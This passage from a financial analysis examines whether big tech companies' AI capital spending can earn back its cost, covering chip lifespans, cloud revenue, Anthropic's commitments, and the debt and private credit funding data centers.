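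Suppliers' net income can include gains that did not come from customers. When Anthropic sells new shares at a higher price, Amazon raises the value of the stake it already holds and counts the increase as profit. This added $9.5 billion before tax in the third quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), and about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The second gain was more than twice Amazon's net income of $20.7 billion in the following quarter. Operating profit is therefore a much better guide than net income to whether AI spending is paying off.

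### What a year's capex has to earn

A company that buys a chip has to recover its price before the chip becomes worthless, and its funders expect a return in the meantime. Economists combine the two in the user cost of capital, which is what an asset must earn each year to cover its loss of value and the return its funders require. If the asset loses value evenly over its life, the formula is:

yearly earnings needed = purchase price × (1 ÷ life in years + required return)

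How much revenue the spending needs depends on how much of it goes into short-lived equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) priced a 200-megawatt campus for training AI, which draws about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 US homes. The buildings cost about $2.2 billion, the power connections $0.4 billion, and the chips and other computing hardware $5.6 billion. Computing hardware is about two-thirds of the total, close to Alphabet's 65%.

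Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend up to $740 billion combined on capex in 2026. Under the same split, $493 billion of that would go to hardware and $247 billion to buildings and power. Suppose the hardware lasts five years, the buildings and power equipment last twenty, and funders require a return of 10% a year. The hardware must then earn 30% of its price each year (20% for lost value and 10% for the return), or $148 billion. The buildings and power equipment must earn 15%, or $37 billion. The total is $185 billion a year, a quarter of the purchase price, on top of the cost of electricity, repairs and staff.

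| Hardware life | Hardware must earn | Buildings and power must earn | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $132 billion | $37 billion | $169 billion |
| Five years | $148 billion | $37 billion | $185 billion |
| Four years | $173 billion | $37 billion | $210 billion |
| Three years | $214 billion | $37 billion | $251 billion |

If chips last three years instead of five, the required revenue rises by 36%. Raising the required return to 15%, the rate Wachter and Wachter use, adds $37 billion to every total in the table.

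The formula slightly overstates the revenue older equipment needs, because it applies the return to the full purchase price every year. With level payments, as on a mortgage, an owner would need about $159 billion a year if the hardware lasts five years and $227 billion if it lasts three. However, a chip usually earns most when it is new, so the owner can't count on level income.

These sums each cover a single year's purchases. If the companies spent $740 billion a year for five years, everything they had bought would need to earn about $814 billion in the fifth year, even if the return were calculated only on the equipment's remaining value.

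### How long chips last

Companies' accounts are a poor guide to how long chips last, because the companies choose the lifespan themselves. According to Wachter and Wachter, large technology companies usually assumed before 2022 that servers lasted three or four years. Microsoft and Alphabet then moved from four years to six, which raised Microsoft's operating profit by an estimated $3.7 billion in the first year and cut Alphabet's depreciation (the cost it records as equipment loses value) by $3.9 billion. Meta moved to five and a half years.

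Amazon had also raised its estimate of useful life to six years, but in February 2025 it went back to five for some of its servers and networking equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development. The quarter before, it had recorded a $920 million charge for equipment it retired early. Amazon's reversal is the most informative of these changes because it lowered Amazon's own reported profits. Some estimates put the useful life of heavily used AI chips at only two to three years.

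A chip can stop being worth running long before it breaks. Its owner has to keep paying for electricity and space, and once newer chips do the same work for less, the rent on an old one may no longer cover those costs. While computing is as scarce as it was in late 2026, customers keep renting old chips. An oversupply would force owners to retire chips sooner, at a time when they could least afford to lose the income.

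Buildings may not last twenty years either. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of ordinary servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can draw 80 to 120 and often needs liquid cooling, so many older data centers are unsuitable for AI. But the life of the buildings affects the payback much less than the life of the chips. If buildings and power equipment lasted only ten years, the companies would need another $12 billion a year, compared with another $66 billion if chips lasted three years instead of five.

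### Cloud revenue against the requirement

Investors watch the revenue of the three largest cloud businesses most closely. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) compiles their results for the third quarter of 2026.

| Cloud business | Revenue, Q3 2025 | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth | Operating profit, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $33.0 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion |
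| Microsoft Azure | $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% | not published |
| Google Cloud | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion |
| Total | $70.6 billion | $109.9 billion | 56% | |

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent $288 billion on capex in 2025. If each dollar has to earn 25 cents a year, that spending has to earn $72 billion a year. In one year the three companies added $39 billion of quarterly revenue, or about $157 billion at an annual rate, which was enough to cover that even if running costs took half of the new revenue.

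The three companies expect to spend about $590 billion on capex in 2026, which will require much more revenue. That spending must earn about $148 billion a year after running costs. If those costs take a third of revenue (an assumption, since the companies don't publish the figure), they need $221 billion of new revenue, or 50% growth on their current annual rate of $440 billion. If the chips last only three years, they need $300 billion, or 68% growth. They grew 56% over the past year, which is between the two.

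The estimate probably overstates the revenue needed, because some of the capex replaces old servers that existing revenue already pays for, and some goes to search, office software or warehouses. But part of the growth in cloud revenue comes from ordinary computing, which would have grown without AI. Meta, whose capex is not in this comparison, has to earn its return mainly by selling more advertising, and it is hard to tell how much of the extra advertising is due to AI.

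Shortages suggest that the demand is real for now. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as soon as it is ready, according to a Chinese-language report of the call (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Jassy has an interest in saying so, but if he were badly wrong, he would have to explain himself to investors within months.

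Profits have risen too. AWS and Google Cloud together earned about $14 billion more operating profit than in the same quarter of 2025, or $55 billion more at an annual rate. Operating profit is calculated after depreciation, so the increase only has to cover the funders' return. A 10% return on what Amazon and Alphabet spent in 2025 would be $22 billion, which the increase comfortably exceeds. That margin is not final, because depreciation starts only when equipment goes into use, and much of the cost of 2026's purchases has yet to appear.

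AI can also reduce the same companies' revenue. Chittum reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and that some investors fear AI is drawing users away from search. If revenue merely moves from search advertising to AI subscriptions, Alphabet has no additional money to pay for its data centers, and it may be worse off because answering a question with AI takes more computing than an ordinary search.

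### Backlogs and the customers behind them

A cloud company's backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted to buy but the company has not yet delivered. According to 鲍, AWS's backlog was $578 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the figure a year earlier and equal to about three years of sales at the current rate. Wachter and Wachter report from Oracle's filings that its backlog had reached $553 billion early in 2026, more than eight times the revenue Oracle expected for that financial year.

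Anthropic has signed for years of computing and must pay even if it doesn't use it, whereas NASA's suppliers depended on a Congress that voted money one year at a time. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitments at about $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. Few government contractors ever had orders this large. But Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so they have to spend first. If AWS's backlog includes the whole $110 billion, Anthropic accounts for 19% of it.

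OpenAI is the other large customer. Wachter and Wachter based their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on contracts in which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's own AI chips, enough to draw seven gigawatts between them. Oracle's backlog also depends heavily on large AI contracts. If one developer failed, Amazon and Oracle could probably find another use for the capacity, but not at the same price if the failure came from weak demand for AI in general.

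Van Nieuwerburgh points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit ratings and that neither could support building on this scale alone. They rent chips from the hyperscalers and in effect rely on the hyperscalers' credit to get the data centers built. A long contract therefore protects a hyperscaler if a customer changes its mind, but offers little protection if the customer runs out of money. Congress, by contrast, could cancel a crash program, but it could also raise taxes to pay for one.

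### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic's accounts became public in October and November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares on the stock market for the first time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the November 2 filing that third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. An operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million.

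Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% over the quarter, down from 144% in the previous one. Growth of 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, but Anthropic tells investors that it expects growth to keep slowing.

The operating loss is weak evidence of low demand. Anthropic spent $5 billion renting computing at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under a long contract, and it is unlikely to have done so without customers waiting. The net loss of $23.3 billion is even weaker evidence, because most of it is an accounting charge that Anthropic recorded when its convertible notes (loans that lenders can exchange for shares) became more valuable. OpenAI's income statement shows a similar gap, of about $40 billion, between its operating and net losses.

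The main worry is Anthropic's commitment to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments. The $895.4 billion equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Rijo writes that the commitments run over the next two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to $45 billion a year, about two-thirds of current annual revenue, but the payments on the cloud contracts will probably come sooner.

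Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue as of June 2026, according to Kahn, just over 1% of what it has promised its suppliers. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, but so far they have spent more. Rijo cites a retention figure of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million in the past year. Customers could also cut their spending quickly, though companies that have built their software or daily work around Claude would find that costly.

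Investors can cover a gap between revenue and spending for a while. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. That is almost a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but under 7% of the company's commitments.

### Falling prices and close rivals

Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a seller's price falls 13-fold, it must sell 13 times as much to keep the same revenue.

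Whether buyers respond that strongly depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A 13-fold fall in price raises revenue by two-thirds if the elasticity is 1.2, but cuts it by 40% if the elasticity is 0.8. A modest difference in how customers respond therefore determines whether revenue rises or falls, and nobody can know the elasticity for uses that don't exist yet.

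The evidence so far suggests that AI use is growing faster than prices are falling. Amazon says that its Bedrock service, which offers models from several developers, processed about 17 times as many tokens as a year before, while the 500 largest US companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. If both figures applied to the same customers, the average price of a token fell by about 60%. Anthropic's filing separates the effects of price and use more clearly. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so heavier use added about ten times as much revenue as the cuts removed.

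Customers often move to a better model instead of buying last year's ability more cheaply, so the average price they pay falls by less than 13-fold a year. Better software also lets an old chip do more work. If hardware improves by 30% a year, as Berg and Ho assume, the remaining tenfold fall must come from better algorithms or thinner profit margins. Suppose it all came from algorithms that ran equally well on old chips. The price of each answer would fall 13-fold, but an old chip would produce ten times as many answers, so its income would fall by only about 23% a year. That rate of decline fits a working life of four or five years better than one of two years.

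Thinner margins caused by competition are more dangerous. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so any company with chips can sell access to it for little more than the cost of running it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models in early December 2026. A developer that spends billions on a new model may therefore have only a few months before customers can get something similar from a cheaper seller.

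Price competition would cut into the training of new AI models long before it threatened the sale of existing ones. If rivals had forced Anthropic to halve its prices in the first half of 2026 and usage had not increased, its revenue would have been about $8 billion. That would have covered the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers, but not the $9.7 billion for research computing as well.

Hyperscalers are safer, at least at first, because they rent out chips no matter which model runs on them. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, and he expects most companies to use several. This would suit Amazon well, as long as the developers could still pay for the computing they have ordered.

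### What the investment implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter approach the question from the other end. Instead of asking whether AI is productive enough to justify the investment, they ask how productive the companies must believe it to be. In their model a company keeps adding AI capital until the last dollar of it earns exactly its user cost:

α × (z ÷ K)<sup>1−α</sup> = r + δ

K is the amount of AI capital, such as chips and data centers, and z is the productivity of the AI sector. α is capital's share of output, which they set at one-third. The left side is the extra yearly output from one more dollar of capital, which falls as companies build more. The right side is the user cost, with a required return r of 15% and a yearly loss of value δ of 25%, so each dollar must earn 40 cents. (The full equation also has a term for the chance of future productivity jumps, which they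 leave out for the years to 2027.)

If r and δ don't change, the ratio of productivity (z) to capital (K) can't change either. A company that wants 2.7 times as much capital must therefore believe that productivity has risen to 2.7 times its previous level.

To get that number, they start from the $155 billion that the five hyperscalers invested in 2022. If this only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies' capital was worth $620 billion (155 ÷ 0.25). From 2024 to 2027 they are on course to invest $2,452 billion. Suppose productivity jumps by a factor J at the start. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of the old capital and expand the total from $620 billion to J times that amount. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger total. This gives:

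2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 0.75J)

The solution is J = 2.69. It doesn't depend on the required return, r, but it does depend on how long the equipment lasts. A mix of twenty-year buildings and five-year hardware like that on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus loses 15% of its value a year, and at that rate the same formula gives a J of about 2.2.

They assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three possible outcomes.

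| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP from AI | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter set the probability of each jump at 50% to express the greatest possible uncertainty, not as an estimate. Even the moderate scenario is far more optimistic than the forecast they cite from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years.

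The last column matters most for how long the surge lasts. In the moderate scenario, all the companies' investment through 2027 earns its required return. Their yearly investment still falls to $441 billion, about 60% below the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027, because they have finished expanding and only replace what wears out. Apollo's spending fell for a similar reason once NASA had its rockets. The need to replace chips keeps AI spending from falling as far as Apollo's did, but in this model it keeps growing only if AI continues to produce large jumps in productivity.

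### Investment shows what managers believe

The inference holds only if the companies are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that investment reflects the productivity jump managers believe has happened, and that managers in a bubble believe in one too. Telephone companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and applying the same equation to their spending would have implied a large rise in productivity. If AI turns out to be less useful than it seems, customers will refuse to pay for more of it, and the investments will lose money.

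Companies can also overbuild when they are right about the technology, because if each hyperscaler expects to win most of the market, together they will build more than it needs. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity jumps range from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so every company is acting as if AI had at least doubled its productivity. The overall figure therefore does not come from one reckless spender. The five may still not all earn their money back, because expectations that are reasonable for each company alone might be impossible for all of them to meet.

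The paper also gives reasons the figure could be too low, such as cautious managers or companies holding back capacity to keep prices high. Neither reason applies to companies that are doubling their capital spending while customers wait for chips.

Users' spending is better evidence of AI's value than investment is, because users have less to lose if they are wrong about it. A business that gets nothing from Claude can stop paying within weeks, but a hyperscaler with signed chip orders and half-built data centers will find reasons to finish building.

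## Borrowing and outside investors, and how that money could stop

Through 2024, hyperscalers paid for nearly all their capital spending with cash from their own businesses. By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were each spending more than their businesses brought in, and the surge depended partly on bond buyers, shareholders, landlords and private lenders. If those funders withdrew while customers kept paying, hyperscalers could probably hold their spending near its 2026 level, but they could not keep doubling it. If customers also paid less, spending would fall and the debts would remain.

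### When capex overtook cash flow

Epoch AI used company filings to estimate when the five hyperscalers' capex would overtake their operating cash flow. It added up the companies' quarterly operating cash flow and cash capex, then fitted a steady growth rate to each total from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew about 23% a year and capex about 70%. If both trends continued, the two totals would meet around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero.

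Capex was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so the ratio of capex to cash flow was rising 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). At that rate, a company that spent half of its cash flow on capex would be spending all of it about two years later.

The date is approximate. Fitting the cash-flow trend from an earlier starting point moves the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI presents the result as an extension of past trends, not a full forecast, because AI sales could make operating cash flow grow faster than before.

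The actual third-quarter results, which a Chinese-language report, Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉* (2026), sets side by side, came out close to the estimate for the group.

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Share price after results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion | down about 7% after hours |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion | down 12.6% the next day |
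| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion | down |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion | up over 2% after hours |

Together the four companies spent $26 billion more than they took in. Oracle had started spending more than it took in well before then. Its capex in the year to May 2026 was $55.7 billion, or 174% of its operating cash flow (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026, *AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure*).

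The predicted dates for individual companies were less accurate. EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, which means it turned negative about three quarters earlier than predicted. Meta's turned negative a year early.

Part of these cash shortfalls was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter and built up stocks of its own AI chips to sell, but even without the fine, its free cash flow would have been about minus $4 billion. Meta is a weaker case because its shortfall was only $2.1 billion, and Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that billions of dollars in legal settlements reduced its free cash flow as well as its profit.

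The fourth quarter will probably be worse for both Alphabet and Meta. To reach its full-year plan, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in those three months, compared with operating cash flow of about $42 billion in the third quarter. Meta has to spend $49–59 billion, compared with about $33 billion.

Microsoft's surplus looks a little better than it is. The late deliveries cut its spending to $45.2 billion from the planned $50 billion or so, though it would still have been well in surplus had it spent the other $5 billion. It also uses finance leases more than the others do. These let a company take equipment now and pay for it over several years, which keeps much of the cost out of this year's free cash flow.

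### What the share prices show

Alphabet's share price fall was its largest in one day since the company went public. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) cites intraday estimates that the company had lost $480 billion to $511 billion in market value. That loss is more than fifty times the quarter's cash shortfall, so investors must have been reacting to more than one quarter's spending.

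MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) points to revenue slightly below forecasts and fears that AI is hurting the search business. Amazon's case is also mixed, because D'Innocenzio reports a cautious holiday sales forecast as well as the worries about cash.

Share returns over a longer period are better evidence that shareholders have become wary of capital spending. FactSet (2026) found that four of the five hyperscalers trailed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the twelve months to July 2026. Investors had moved their money from the companies buying chips to the companies selling them.

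### Where the outside money comes from

Bonds are the largest source that outsiders can measure. Stefan Hepp's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, published by Chicago Booth, reports that hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and about $120 billion in 2025. The Bank of England expects more than $305 billion in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider relatively unlikely to default.

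Amazon has borrowed the most. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, puts Amazon's 2026 bonds at about $99 billion, Alphabet's at $80 billion, and Meta's and Oracle's at $25 billion each. Microsoft has issued none.

Large technology companies had long bought back their own shares, but in June 2026 Alphabet arranged to sell $84.75 billion of new ones, a record for an already listed company. Only $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capital spending. The other $40 billion mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards, which Alphabet would otherwise have paid in cash. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. That was more than four times its $9.1 billion shortfall, presumably to prepare for larger bills.

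Leases are harder to count because a hyperscaler can sign a long lease on a data center that someone else borrows money to build, and this does not appear as a debt on the hyperscaler's balance sheet until the lease begins. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Moody's, a rating agency, found about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, including $660 billion off their balance sheets. FactSet puts the off-balance-sheet part at about $820 billion, while S&P, another rating agency, counts $675 billion of leases that companies have signed but not started. The definitions and dates vary, but every estimate is close to a year of hyperscalers' capex.

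Many of these buildings are paid for with private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. Few of the loan terms are public. Chicago Booth gives the following totals, though the private credit figure is an estimate.

| Type of debt | Amount outstanding |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans to data center projects | $250 billion |
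| Private credit | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
| Loans secured on chips and other equipment | $35 billion |

If the categories don't overlap, they add up to nearly $1.1 trillion. Asset-backed securities are bonds that pay their holders from a particular set of rents or loan payments. If a borrower stops paying a loan secured on chips, the lender can take the chips and sell them, as a bank can with a house. But nobody yet knows what large numbers of used AI chips would sell for.

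Public bond markets have provided more money than the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025. The bank expected outside capital to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed from 2025 to 2028, including about $800 billion of private credit and only $200 billion of corporate bonds. Hyperscalers will have issued more than $400 billion of bonds in the first two years, though some of that may replace older debt. The greater use of corporate bonds makes the funding somewhat sturdier, because repayment depends on whole companies rather than single buildings.

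### How chipmakers support their customers' loans

Many of the more complicated deals use a special-purpose company, which exists only to own certain assets and owe the debt on them. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created one to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing. It buys chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the special-purpose company sells the chips. Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall for the senior lenders.

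Because of that promise, the senior lenders accepted an interest rate close to what Broadcom itself would pay. But Broadcom would most likely have to honor the promise at a time when AI companies were failing, used chips were cheap, and its own sales were falling. Chicago Booth compares this promise to the guarantees that insurers gave on mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Nvidia made a smaller promise of this kind in September 2025, when it agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of unsold capacity from CoreWeave through early 2032.

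### Meta's Hyperion data center

The best documented of these deals is for Meta's Hyperion, a roughly $30 billion data center with about two gigawatts of capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh describes its financing in detail.

Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion, which values the total equity at roughly $3 billion. The joint company, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. S&P rated the debt A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

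Debt covers about 90% of the project, so a fall of about 10% in the project's value would wipe out the owners' stake. Meta's own debt ratio, measured against the book value of its shares, was 25% at the end of 2025.

Lenders wanted steady payments for 20 years, but Meta didn't want to commit to one building for that long. They settled on five four-year leases running from 2029 to 2049. At each renewal, Meta can give up all or part of the site. Beignet then offers whatever Meta gives up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if it sells for less than an agreed minimum. This is called a residual value guarantee.

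Meta will have to pay either the rent or any shortfall under the guarantee. But US accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet until it renews a lease or gives up part of the site.

Meta pays for this treatment through higher rent. Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. On $27 billion, the difference is about $270 million a year at first and more than $5 billion over the life of the debt.

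Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name, so the deal is not a sign that it was short of funds. Van Nieuwerburgh's explanation is that Meta wanted to protect its share price. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and might stop doing so if its accounts showed heavy debts and buildings. The deal costs Meta an extra $270 million a year, a small amount for a company that made $13 billion of operating profit in one quarter, even after large legal costs.

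The loan probably pays for little besides buildings and power. At Van Nieuwerburgh's costs for a typical training campus, two gigawatts of buildings and power connections would come to about $26 billion, and the computing hardware to fill them another $56 billion. Meta would have to find most of the hardware money elsewhere. Lending against the buildings and power connections is sensible because they last longest, but they would be worth much less if nobody wanted to put chips in them.

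Meta also owns 20% of a project in Texas, where it will start paying rent in 2028. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the Louisiana and Texas sites at $41 billion.

### How a funding stop could unfold

The AI surge has not experienced anything like a full funding stop. The contracts make the sequence below likely, and some of its early steps had already appeared in 2026.

A halt in funding would probably begin with doubts about whether AI will earn enough. In July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading US systems, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Either could reduce sales of computing power. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value before prices partly recovered.

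Most such scares go no further than a fall in share prices, which doesn't reduce a company's cash. If a data center's tenant can still pay the rent, the owner can keep repaying its lenders.

If the doubts last, lenders charge more. Oracle is closest to this point. On July 9, S&P cut its rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade level, citing rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Oracle still plans to raise about $40 billion in its current financial year, and another cut would push it into the speculative grade, where fewer investors will lend.

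Elsewhere, lenders were mostly calm in late 2026. Brill reports that investment-grade companies were borrowing at rates less than 0.8 percentage points above the US government's. But lenders have begun to ask for faster repayment and prefer finished buildings to construction sites. Investors offered 2.5 times the $25 billion that Amazon wanted from one bond sale, down from 3.2 times in March.

Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes part of the recent increase to a conflict in the Middle East that has raised energy prices, and says AI borrowing may also be contributing to the increase.

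Higher interest rates would hurt some borrowers more than others. A one-percentage-point rise on $305 billion of new bonds would cost hyperscalers about $3 billion a year, while Microsoft alone makes $46 billion of operating profit in a quarter. For a project like Hyperion, the same rise on $27 billion of debt would cost $270 million a year, or 9% of the owners' $3 billion stake.

The most dangerous step is a failure to refinance. Loans to data center projects tend to run for much shorter periods than hyperscalers' bonds, so many borrowers will need new loans to repay old ones. Suppose a company still owes $5 billion when its loan comes due, on chips it had expected to be worth $7 billion at that point. If used chips are selling badly, they might be worth $4 billion. A lender offering 70% of their value would provide $2.8 billion, and the company would have to find the other $2.2 billion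 itself, even if it had never missed a payment.

Lenders can prevent a default at this point by extending the loan, and they often have reason to, because selling the chips would lower chip prices further. Guarantees from chipmakers or tenants may also cover the gap. Both remedies work less well when many borrowers are in trouble at once.

Companies that can't refinance then cancel whatever orders they can. Hyperscalers might also move their work out of rented data centers and into ones they own, which would pass the losses to landlords and their lenders.

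Signed contracts slow this step down. Alphabet told investors in October that it had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations. Some of these commitments run past 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Customers, in turn, have signed contracts for $677 billion of Microsoft's services (Xinhua, *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct*, 2026).

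But the protection a contract offers depends on its exit terms, and a ten-year agreement that a customer can cancel after 90 days offers little. Firm commitments support suppliers' revenue for a while, because buyers must keep paying even when they would rather save the cash.

Once orders fall, Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers would sell less, and some of them also invest in AI companies or guarantee their loans. Share prices would fall for both suppliers and their customers, making it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. After a 12.6% fall like Alphabet's, a company has to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. Model developers would suffer most, because they still need investors' money to pay for part of the computing they have promised to buy. If they cut their orders, cloud revenue would fall and the original doubts would look justified.

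### How fast, and who would lose

A collapse within days is unlikely. Chicago Booth points out that, unlike banks in 2008, many lenders to AI projects don't depend heavily on short-term borrowing, and their loans are rarely traded. Trouble would probably appear over many months, in the form of delayed projects, harder refinancing and quiet write-downs.

The same analysis tests a severe case in which AI-related shares lose $10–14 trillion and lenders lose $60–140 billion, or roughly 6–13% of the debt total above. The share losses are assumed, not forecast. Private credit funds would take the first lending losses, which would reach pension plans, university endowments and some insurers, while banks mostly hold safer claims. Lending losses of that size would do limited damage to the wider financial system but could still end new lending to data centers for years.

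### What hyperscalers could pay for alone

If outside funding stopped, cash-rich companies would do the most to keep investment going. By a rough calculation, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than they brought in during the third quarter. Without outside money or savings, that shortfall would have forced a cut of about a fifth in the combined capex of those three companies and Microsoft. Amazon's cut would have been by far the largest, at more than 40%, while Microsoft would not have needed to cut at all.

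The five hyperscalers are set to depend more on outside money. Murugaboopathy and Dogra calculate from analysts' forecasts that the companies' annual capex will rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow will rise by $340 billion. That is $1.57 of extra capex for each extra dollar of operating cash flow. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. S&P, whose forecast also includes SpaceX, similarly expects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery by 2029.

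Wachter and Wachter estimated 2027 capex at $1,090 billion. Without the missing $200 billion, the companies could still spend about $890 billion, somewhat more than they plan to spend in 2026. Spending growth would fall from around 40% to between 10% and 20%. Actual spending would be lower because Microsoft would not lend its surplus to Amazon, but companies could offset some of this by ending share buybacks. Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to its shareholders in the third quarter. Jassy told Amazon's investors that the company could fund its plan.

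These figures suggest that hyperscalers could probably keep their capex near its current level without outside money, but could not keep increasing it. This assumes that customers continue to pay, and it covers only the hyperscalers' own capex. Without outside money, construction would stop much sooner on data centers that developers build with borrowed money and rent to hyperscalers, and on anything a model developer builds with investors' cash.

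### The Bank of England's warning and the reply

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI's financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is concerned that lenders, suppliers and customers are now so closely connected that trouble in one place is more likely to spread. It also found that recent market swings had done little damage elsewhere.

According to Dow Jones, the Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that this figure includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment as well as debt, and that it counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler. A promise to buy chips differs from a loan because the buyer receives chips in return, but the company may still have to pay at a bad time.

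Many investors reply that these companies are very profitable and owe little. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%. FactSet puts the five hyperscalers' total debt at about $700 billion. All of them except Oracle owe roughly one year's EBITDA or less, which is profit before subtracting interest, tax and the falling value of equipment. Brill says hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024 while their yearly EBITDA has risen by $323 billion, so their debt burden has barely grown.

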